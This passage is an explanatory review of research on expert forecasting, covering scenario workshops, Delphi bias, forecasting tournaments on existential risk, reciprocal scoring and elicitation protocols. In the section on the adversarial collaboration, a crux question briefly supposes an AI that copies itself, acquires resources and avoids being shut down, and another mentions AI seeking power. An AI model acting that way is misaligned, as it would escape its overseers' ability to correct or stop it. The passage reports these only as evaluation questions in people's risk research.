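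An experiment with a control group found nearly the opposite. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, had 186 people read no scenario, one or two before forecasting a quantity over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts, and two conflicting scenarios did not leave people less confident than one. Uncertainty, which was measured separately, did vary with the number and type of scenarios. This matters to an organiser because a panellist can give a wider range and also feel surer of it.

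Both experiments used students. The best evidence on experts comes from Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They ran one-day workshops at three American transport agencies that wanted advice on highways, ports and railways for the next thirty years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners. Each expert first said privately whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers assigned the experts at random to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. Each group studied and discussed its own scenario in the morning, and everyone compared all the scenarios in the afternoon. The experts answered the same questions again after each session.

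The scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. At the ocean port that hosted the second workshop, the experts changed 70 per cent of their 285 judgments by the end of the day, but their average confidence was 81 per cent both before and after. At the first agency they changed 55 per cent, again with no significant overall change in confidence.

The morning session shifted the experts' judgments towards what would suit their assigned scenario, although they knew that they had seen only one of several possible futures. When a group had voted an investment useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the judgments that members changed became more favourable to it, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgments. When a group had voted an investment wasteful, 69 per cent of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. The questionnaire had asked what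 the agency should do, without assuming that the scenario would come true.

The experts themselves decided which investments counted as useful by placing poker chips on a group sheet, discussing the result and changing their votes if they wished. Some of the match between a group's vote and its members' later advice may therefore reflect people being consistent, or following their group, more than the scenario's effect. The experts were also less likely to change judgments they already felt sure of. At both agencies they changed about 36 per cent of the judgments they had held with the highest confidence, compared with about 70 per cent of the rest at the first agency.

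The third workshop showed a benefit. Twenty-seven experts chose how firmly a federal agency should commit its money, and after they saw several scenarios, the share of answers favouring the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 per cent. People who have just pictured four different futures will understandably want to keep their options open. Although this workshop also had no control group, the result gives an agency some reason to hold a similar one if it wants more flexible plans, but much less if it wants to know how likely each future is.

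### Scenarios and forecasting errors

None of these studies measured accuracy, because the outcomes they forecast were decades away. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) could measure it because they invented the data. They showed 68 business students charts of twenty weeks of sales for six products and asked them to forecast the next week. Sales varied randomly around 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Some students also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product.

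Students without scenarios missed by 16.9 units on average. Those with mild scenarios missed by 24.3 units and those with strong ones by 23.4, both around 40 per cent worse. A standard forecasting program missed by 10.7. Almost all the students in every group, with or without scenarios, were also overconfident and greatly underestimated how much sales varied. Goodwin and colleagues think the students paid attention to whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure. If sales had just risen by chance, the optimistic scenario seemed to explain the rise, and the students ignored the pessimistic one.

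The scenarios in this experiment contained no useful information, since the researchers had fixed the true answer in advance. A real scenario might draw attention to a new law or a rival product, and that benefit might outweigh the harm. Still, the experiment shows that a balanced pair of stories need not lead to a balanced forecast. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* similarly reports that people who saw a second, opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts based on the original, and were more confident in them, than people who saw only the original.

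Scenarios do seem to help people give up a failing plan. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) ran a business game that players could win only by changing strategy. Players who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and switch to it, although the effect was weaker for those who had been very successful with the old one. Technology panelists who built their careers on one approach resemble that last group.

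The evidence overall is thin. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, count 23 approaches to building scenarios, few of which anyone has tested. They think no experiment on scenario planning has combined a random sample of the relevant people with random assignment to groups, and they doubt that this is feasible inside a real organisation. They also tried and failed to reproduce Schoemaker's result. Derbyshire (2023), replying to Schoemaker, accepts that the 1993 paper did not directly test whether the bias caused the wider ranges. Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of the Danish kind of workshop, in which citizens and officials discuss prepared stories.

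### Whether technology panels err in one direction

Checking whether experts who share a storyline err in the same direction requires going back to old forecasts, which few organisers do. Even Belton, Cuhls and Wright's review of 42 large Delphi surveys assessed how well the organisers had run them, not how often the forecasts came true.

Energy costs are one of the few areas where researchers have compared expert forecasts with those from simple formulas. In 2021 Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon checked past forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Experts had given some of the forecasts as probability ranges, and the others came from formulas that extend past cost trends. The formulas' 90 per cent ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. Nearly all the forecasts of both kinds underestimated how far costs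 would fall.

Group discussion and loyalty to a popular story don't fully explain the experts' error, because formulas, which are subject to neither, made a similar one. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, as government policies and growing markets pushed costs down faster than before. Engineers could not easily have foreseen this, which supports the earlier warning about forecasting outcomes that depend on behaviour. The experts did worse than the formulas mainly because their ranges were too narrow. If a ministry had asked more engineers of the same kind, the average forecast would have been steadier but still too high.

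Other panels have been far too optimistic. Gordon and Helmer's 1964 panel expected controlled fusion power by about the mid-1980s, but forty years after that date nobody was selling electricity from fusion. Perhaps experts underestimate progress in products already on the market, where growing sales keep lowering the cost, and overestimate it in devices that nobody has managed to build. A few cases can't establish that, but they do show that an organiser can't correct for shared error by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years from every date a panel gives.

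### Three futures for 2030

Ready-made scenarios can cause trouble even in a careful survey, as a recent question about artificial intelligence shows. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risks, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts monthly questions to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. One of the first questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. Participants forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average forecasts were 23 per cent for rapid progress and 28 per cent for slow, leaving 49 per cent for moderate.

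*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to the survey's "slow" scenario. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The survey offered no option in which AI stagnated or improved only a little, so anyone who expected that had to choose "slow". The critic also worried that the description would anchor everyone to a more ambitious idea of ordinary progress.

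One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow one, and that the panellists could understand this. Adding more scenarios would have lengthened an already long question, and other questions in the survey covered a wider range of outcomes. Some participants had complained that the slow scenario had already come true. The critic answered that even sophisticated respondents are open to anchoring, and that nobody can measure the effect of a set of options from the answers to one version.

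The critic is right that the design of the answer options can affect the answers. In a 1985 experiment, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. When the answer options started low, 16 per cent reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 38 per cent when the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours". The respondents apparently took the middle of the scale to be normal and placed themselves in relation to it. LEAP's participants were judging the future of a technology, which is harder than estimating their own television viewing, and about half of their forecast votes went to the middle option. That could be their real opinion or an effect of having a middle option.

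The critic's doubts about the content of the slow scenario have held up less well. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the sentence about freelance jobs looks modest. The critic also pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable, general household robot until 2032. But the robots in the slow scenario are clumsier than that and need human guidance, so the two forecasts don't necessarily conflict. Even if the scenario was realistic, the question may still not have let sceptics express their view. The institute could find out by giving half of the panel a fourth option, in which AI barely improves. If the new option took votes only from "slow", the original options did little to distort the other two figures.

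The institute had also misreported the answers. Its announcement gave a 23 per cent chance of a future in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer. Participants had forecast only what share of panellists would call that description the closest of the three, and panellists could choose it even if AI had written no prize-worthy novel. The institute's author quickly agreed to add the words "best matching". It took longer to convince the institute that it had made a subtler error by treating a share of votes as a probability.

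To see the difference, let *P* be the probability that an expert gives to rapid progress. Let *a* be the share of panellists who the expert thinks would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and *b* the share who would choose it anyway if progress were slower. The share that the expert should expect is

*P* × *a* + (1 − *P*) × *b*.

An expert who gives rapid progress a 25 per cent chance, with *a* at 80 per cent and *b* at 4 per cent, should answer 23 per cent. So should an expert who gives it only a 10 per cent chance but expects more panellists to get carried away, with *a* at 80 per cent and *b* at 17 per cent. The published figure is therefore consistent with either belief, and with many others.

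The share will always equal the probability, whatever *P* is, only if the future panel is certain to be unanimous and right, so that *a* is 100 per cent and *b* is zero. With other values of *a* and *b*, the two can match only by coincidence. The author defended the original presentation partly by appealing to the wisdom of crowds, and a panel in 2030 may well be a good judge. But some panellists will surely disagree about what counts as rapid, just as they already disagreed about whether slow progress had happened.

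The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. LEAP uses squared error, under which the best answer is the expected share. Someone who instead gave the most likely outcome would answer 4 per cent in the first example and 17 per cent in the second, so the more sceptical expert would give the higher number. Few people work this out in the middle of a long survey. One participating superforecaster later admitted reading the question as asking for a plain probability, and others probably did the same.

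By early December 2025 the institute had changed both its report and its announcement to state that the average expert expected 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It had a sensible reason to ask about votes, because nobody can objectively score a forecast that progress will be "rapid", but the institute can count votes in 2030 and reward accurate forecasts. Reciprocal scoring, which tournaments use for questions that will take decades to settle, also asks people to predict a group's answer. The institute says that the report's main findings do not depend on this question, which was one of 18.

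Correcting the wording can't recover what the participants meant, because some answered with a share of votes and others with a probability. If the institute had also asked directly for the probability of each scenario, it would have learned the participants' own opinions and could still have scored the votes.

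## What forecasting tournaments show about persuasion and accuracy

Unlike Delphi surveys, forecasting tournaments use scoring that penalises participants for shading their estimates toward the median. They also drop the organiser's filtered summary, and participants often argue directly on message boards where everyone can see which username made each forecast. This exposes them to one another's opinions, while the scoring gives them a reason to resist the bad ones.

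Prizes can also push forecasters away from the consensus. If only the top five of 400 win money, a sensible forecast close to everyone else's will rarely win, and a contestant may do better by gambling on an extreme answer. A scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if pay rises steadily with score.

### Teams in the Good Judgment Project

The best test of combining open argument with scored forecasts is the Good Judgment Project, an annual tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, according to Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It*. The organisers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in small online teams, whose members could share news articles and question one another's reasoning. Everyone still entered their own probabilities, and most questions were about political and economic events due within a year. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that the teams were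 more accurate than the lone forecasters. Philip Tetlock, who led the project with Mellers, later put the first-year difference at 23 per cent.

The Zurich students who saw only one another's numbers gained much less. Team members could share facts as well as opinions, and relevant facts also helped most in RAND's experiments. The organisers had coached team members to challenge one another and avoid groupthink, so uncoached teams might have done worse.

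After the first year, the organisers put the best performers, the superforecasters, into teams of their own. In 2021 Ville Satopää and colleagues analysed why training, teamwork and this sorting had each improved accuracy. All three consistently reduced noise, the random scatter in people's forecasts that is unrelated to the event. Reducing noise helps a single forecaster more than a large panel, whose main problem is shared error. Forecasts of events within a year, on which news keeps arriving, may not contain much shared error.

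### The 2022 tournament on existential risks

The Forecasting Research Institute applied the same approach to questions that nobody can settle for decades. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. (Published accounts differ on which group had 80 members and which had 89.)

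The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each mixed team read another team's summary of its arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout. The institute paid for accuracy on questions due by 2030 and used reciprocal scoring for later dates. It also paid for written explanations that persuaded others.

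Superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3 per cent. The question counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. For extinction from all causes, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 1 per cent for superforecasters and 6 per cent for experts. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 9 and 20 per cent. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave a high figure for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others, so they probably disagreed partly about how fragile the world is in general.

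Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the institute paid for persuasion. This is surprising, given that Air Force officers in a Delphi survey followed invented medians. The officers had no stake in the almanac-style facts they were judging, whereas many tournament participants arrived with an opinion about AI. The officers also saw only one median, while tournament participants knew there were two camps and could stay close to their own.

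In an online discussion of the result, several participants blamed the format. One described teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and said that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the reasoning behind it was forgotten. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects and had wanted calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. According to the same discussion, 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so the remaining experts were an unusual group. Of the experts, 42 per cent had attended a meeting of effective altruists, who have long worried about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

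Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for the persistent disagreement. Perfectly rational people who share starting assumptions and know one another's estimates should not keep disagreeing. The participants behaved more like people who look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no outcome will embarrass them soon. In support, the article reports that those most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

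### Checking 38 answers

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

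Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
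| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four results came from a single burst of progress in language models, so together they favour that view by much less, perhaps by not much more than the 2 to 1 or 4 to 1 that one result would give.

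The superforecasters were closer on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters forecast that machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air would remove 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts forecast 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. This loosely fits the earlier guess that experts overestimate devices that hardly anyone sells yet.

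The two groups therefore disagreed but erred in the same direction. Both hydrogen forecasts were too low, so a forecast halfway between them, at $4.00, would have missed by $3.50, compared with $3.00 for the superforecasters and $4.00 for the experts. An organiser who checked the panel for conformity by looking for disagreement would have found plenty, and still received a hydrogen price that was far too low.

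Averaging reduced the errors that participants did not share. The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Participants spent months on the subject, but over two or three years their individual forecasts did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median did not beat the trend formula either, and only weak evidence suggests it did slightly better than the no-change formula. The formulas had an advantage because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

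The institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but every correlation it found between accuracy and participants' risk estimates was close to zero. A modest link is still possible, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If the true correlation between skill and low estimates of risk were 0.3, and a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill and the rest from luck, the correlation in the data would be 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. That is about the smallest correlation that can be distinguished from zero in a sample of 169 people. But a strong link looks unlikely, so neither camp can claim that its short-run record settles the argument about extinction.

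More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

### Eight weeks of looking for a decisive question

A smaller project might do better if a crowded tournament had given people too little time to understand one another. In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and by others in the effective altruism community. The organisers chose both groups for their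 disagreement, so the results don't show how common either view is.

Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They read background material, debated online and met in video calls. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

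The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between the 2100 forecasts of a typical pair from opposite sides from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average.

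This is so small partly for a mathematical reason. Let *c* and *s* be the estimates that a concerned participant and a sceptic give today. Let *c*₁ and *s*₁ be what they would say if the answer to the crux were yes, and *c*₀ and *s*₀ if it were no. Each person's estimate today is already the average of their two future ones, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If both think that yes has probability *q*, the gap they should expect after learning the answer is

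*q*(*c*₁ − *s*₁) + (1 − *q*)(*c*₀ − *s*₀) = *c* − *s*,

which is the gap they have now. A question can only be expected to bring them closer if they disagree about its answer.

Suppose the concerned participant's forecast is 25 per cent. She thinks a yes has a 40 per cent chance, and would move to 31 per cent after a yes or 21 per cent after a no. The sceptic's forecast is 1 per cent. He gives a yes a 10 per cent chance, and would move to 5.5 per cent after a yes or 0.5 per cent after a no. Their forecasts, now 24 points apart, would be 25.5 points apart after a yes and 20.5 after a no. If the chance of a yes is 25 per cent, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is 21.75 points.

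The two camps rarely disagreed much about the near future. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. In the collaboration, economic effects and many measures of AI ability were weak cruxes. The two sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were about research on making AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

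The two groups disagreed less about longer periods. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100 (the medians were 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 for the concerned group). The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

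Two stock framings lay behind these dates, and AI may not fit either. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics put little trust in arguments with many theoretical steps, and the concerned group trusted them more. Eighty hours of discussion can reveal such a difference without giving either side a way to show that its analogy is better.

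Neither side yielded to the other, but participants cared what their own side thought. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly informational influence, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests important new evidence, but they could not rule out a wish to conform. A camp whose members all wait for one another to change their minds could hold its position for a long time, and would look independent to an outsider comparing the two camps.

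### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring is designed for questions that resolve too late to pay forecasters for accuracy, such as those about 2100. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide forecasters with good records into two separate groups and pay each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. If the other group is careful, the best way to predict its median should be to work out the right answer.

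Forecasts that match need not be accurate. In an example from the same paper, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize if their answers match. They could all write 0 without thinking, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all arrive at 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious work, the others have to do it too in order to match.

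Researchers tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities about three and a half weeks ahead, such as the oil price and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, which could win prizes for accuracy under a conventional score, for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or by lottery. The median error was below the lottery group's average error by 0.53 standard deviations with conventional scoring, 0.52 with reciprocal scoring and 0.34 in the lottery group itself. Conventional scoring did somewhat better than reciprocal scoring when the researchers assessed people's whole forecast ranges and not just their central estimates.

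This shows that people try harder when they expect a score of either kind. It is a weak test of conformity because the panel they had to match was more accurate than they were, and they could look up recent figures for every question. Copying a good panel does no harm, but copying becomes dangerous when the panel shares an error and a forecaster who has noticed it can earn more by repeating it.

In the paper's second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters each predicted American deaths from COVID-19 with and without various policies. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Karger and colleagues find this reassuring, and some later research on the policies supports the ranking. But agreement between the teams did not guarantee accuracy, and their forecasts of total deaths were much too low.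 The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the true number was almost 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Nobody can tell how much of the error was due to the scoring, since no team worked without it.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15 per cent on average.

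When forecasters are scored on how closely they match another group's median, their incentive to misreport their beliefs depends on what information they share. Suppose a desalination expert has read the published projections, which point to 2034, and has equally reliable private laboratory evidence that points to 2046. Her honest forecast is 2040. She expects the experts in the other group to have read the same projections and to have private evidence that points, on average, to 2040. If they report honestly, their median should be about 2037, so she would expect to score best by reporting 2037. If she expects them to reason as she does, she should report an even earlier date. When everyone cares only about matching, they all end up at 2034, and the panel's forecast reflects none of their private evidence.

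The mathematical model in *Reciprocal Scoring* avoids this result by assuming that forecasters have only private, unbiased evidence and no shared background. To address private information, the paper recommends large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 per cent. For the brine specialist's knowledge, each person's chance may be closer to 1 per cent, in which case the whole team would miss it 61 per cent of the time. Caring about the truth for its own sake also helps. If the desalination expert and her colleagues all give equal weight to being right and to matching, she reports 2038.

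The 2022 tournament used a safer version that asked participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for their predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Participants did not have to misstate their beliefs to earn the reward, but their own forecasts on questions about 2050 or 2100 earned nothing.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction from every cause. This would support the sceptics if people who are good at predicting forecasts are also good at predicting events. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have discussed forecasts together for years, so they may have known what their friends would say. The institute plans to compare these scores with accuracy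 on the questions that resolve in 2030, which will be the first test of reciprocal scoring over as long as eight years.

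## Ways of asking that protect independent judgment

Scoring does little for a question that resolves in fifteen years, so the organiser of a long-range panel has to protect independent judgment through the choice of panellists and the way of asking. Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, sort five biases by stage. Framing, anchoring and desirability bias (the tendency to think welcome outcomes more likely) affect the first estimates. Once feedback starts, panellists may drift toward the majority (the bandwagon effect) or refuse to give up their first view (belief perseverance). Winkler and Moser argue that organisers can limit all five by adapting the survey design.

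There is better evidence for these biases than for their remedies. In *Desirability bias in foresight*, Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011) analysed six Delphi studies and found that panellists gave welcome developments higher probabilities than neutral ones, and unwelcome developments lower probabilities. This bias shrank over the rounds. Part of the link may arise because people come to like a technology they expect. An organiser can at least ask panellists how much they want each outcome and compare the answers with their forecasts.

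The bandwagon effect and belief perseverance need opposite remedies, because anything that helps panellists resist the majority may also help them ignore a good argument.

### Choosing the panel

Organisers usually choose panellists by reputation. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, checked whether reputation predicts good estimates. In 2016 they asked 76 people, most with a background in marine ecology, to forecast 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish, and later compared the answers with monitoring data for 13 of the measurements.

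Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge was detectably related to accuracy. The most accurate and best-calibrated participants were not among the colleagues whom participants had nominated as experts. The nominations included 85 men and 37 women, yet the women who took part did better. The typical woman's 80 per cent ranges contained the true value 81 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the typical man, and women's ranges were only slightly wider.

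The trial doesn't show that knowledge is useless, since nearly everyone in it knew something about the sea and 13 questions measure anyone's skill poorly. But an organiser probably gains little by waiting for the most eminent expert. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) reach the same conclusion from a wider review in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, and recommend recruiting people who differ in knowledge, experience, age and gender.

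The formula for shared error shows how much such variety could reduce error. Suppose, using invented figures, that the errors of any two membrane engineers have a correlation of 0.4, as do those of any two water economists, but that an engineer's and an economist's errors have a correlation of only 0.1. If *s*² is the variance of one expert's error, the mean forecast of ten engineers has an error variance of 0.46*s*², and adding ninety more engineers reduces it only to 0.41*s*². The mean forecast of five engineers and five economists has an error variance of 0.31*s*². The mixed panel would remain more accurate than the ten engineers until the economists' typical error was about 1.4 times as large as the engineers'.

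Direct evidence that more varied groups forecast better is weak. Wintle, Mascaro and colleagues (2012), in *The Intelligence Game*, ran groups of 6 to 10 people in the forecasting tournament that the Good Judgment Project later won. Their Australian groups, balanced by gender, age, discipline and occupation, beat the tournament's baseline by 51 per cent, while their less varied American groups beat it by 10 per cent. However, the two sets of groups answered different questions, so the Australians may have had easier ones.

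A varied panel does not need to be large. In the reef trial, the average of all 58 people who finished was no more accurate than the typical group of five to nine. The main difficulties are recruiting people from outside one's own network and briefing them. Vicente Oliva warns in *The art in policy Delphi practice* (2026) that briefing can become indoctrination. For example, if the organisers' briefing on desalination opens with the fall in solar prices, the economists will soon make the same mistake as the engineers.

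### Splitting the panel across wordings

An organiser who doesn't know which of two wordings is better can give each to half of the panel. If one wording pushes answers ten years too late and the other six years too early, the average is only two years late. If they push answers ten and four years too late, the average is seven years late, which is worse than using the better wording alone. The organiser can't tell in advance which case applies, but a large gap between the halves is a reason not to trust either date too much.

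A small panel is enough to detect only large gaps between question formats. If an organiser splits twenty experts evenly between two formats and their answers have a standard deviation of ten years, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 4.5 years, so only a gap of nine years or more would be distinguishable from chance. The 17-year gap in the survey of AI researchers would probably show up, but a five-year gap would be hard to tell from chance. An organiser with many questions can do better by asking each expert half of them in one format and half in the other.

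Nobody can yet check whether averaging the two versions brings a long-range forecast closer to the truth.

### Private first estimates

All the main protocols have panellists write down their estimates before hearing anyone else's, according to the 2021 review by Hanea and colleagues. This prevents information cascades and lets the organiser see later how much people changed their estimates.

In Deutsch and Gerard's version of the line experiment, students who wrote down each judgment before seeing the others' answers made far fewer errors in the group's direction. This held even when they knew they would throw the paper away, so the effect did not depend on anyone checking.

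The same commitment can make people stubborn. After ten days of discussion, the typical participant in the reef trial had changed only 3 of 13 best estimates. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of groupthink and thought people had anchored on their own first answers. When participants changed an estimate, they usually improved it, which suggests they changed too few.

### Low, high and best values

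In the four-step question, experts state the lowest realistic value, the highest, their best estimate, and how sure they are that the truth lies between the two limits. This is meant to reduce overconfidence, because ranges tend to be too narrow when the organisers fix the confidence level in advance.

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four-step question on 79 epidemiologists, public health experts, ecologists and biologists in three studies. The experts' 80 per cent ranges contained the true value 68 per cent of the time, which is too seldom but better than in earlier research. In the two studies that compared the versions, the four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations relative to a three-step version with an assigned confidence level. With so few experts, the true effect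 could be anywhere from almost nothing (0.04) to very large (1.18).

Because each expert chooses a different level of confidence, the organisers have to convert the ranges to a common one, usually 80 per cent. They stretch or shrink each side of the range in proportion:

new limit = best estimate + (old limit − best estimate) × 80/confidence.

Suppose a desalination expert gives 2029 as the earliest date, 2060 as the latest and 2036 as the best guess, and is 60 per cent sure the true date falls in that range. Converting this to an 80 per cent range widens each side of the best guess by a third, giving 2027 to 2068. The rule is crude, which is one reason to show experts the converted range and let them correct it.

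Supporters of the method also hope that thinking about the extremes first will improve the best estimate. Wintle and colleagues put the best guess last because people who start with it tend to set the extremes by adding and subtracting about ten points. In their version for probabilities, people give the highest figure while thinking of reasons the event is likely, then the lowest while thinking of reasons it isn't.

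Three online experiments have since tested the order on 550 Canadian and American adults, who estimated percentages such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Giving the range first made the best estimates slightly more accurate overall, by about 0.3 standard deviations, but the difference was not significant in eight of the nine separate comparisons. The order did not significantly affect the width of the ranges, and ranges meant to contain the truth 80 per cent of the time did so only 62 to 67 per cent of the time. An organiser can therefore use the four-step question for the ranges, but should expect it to do little for the central date.

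*A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* describes a more thorough method. In three experiments, people saw every possible outcome, divided into intervals, and gave each interval a probability. This significantly reduced overconfidence, and people continued to consider a broader range of values when they went back to giving ordinary 90 per cent ranges. On the desalination question, panellists would have to give a percentage to "before 2030", "2030 to 2034" and so on, including "after 2060" and "never", which would let sceptics record their view. This method makes the questionnaire much longer. Even with simpler formats, about twenty questions is a reasonable load for a day.

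### Reasons against one's own answer

Experts who have settled on a date tend to remember evidence that fits it. An organiser can counter this by asking why the date might be wrong, as the researchers did with the car dealers in the anchoring experiment. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people were better calibrated after writing down reasons against their chosen answer, while listing reasons for it made no difference. Hu and Simmons (2023) cite this and later work as evidence that considering alternatives reduces overconfidence, but describe the benefit of asking separately for upper and lower limits as slight.

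The method can improve the estimate as well as the confidence. In a 2009 experiment, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to imagine that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy more than it did for people who simply answered twice, probably because the second estimate drew on different knowledge. *Conflict in intensive care units* cites research in which prompting physicians to consider alternative diagnoses improved their accuracy on cases that tend to mislead.

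Asking for too many reasons can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that it had been inevitable, apparently because they struggled to think of ten. People who had to list two did not become more convinced. An organiser should ask for two or three reasons.

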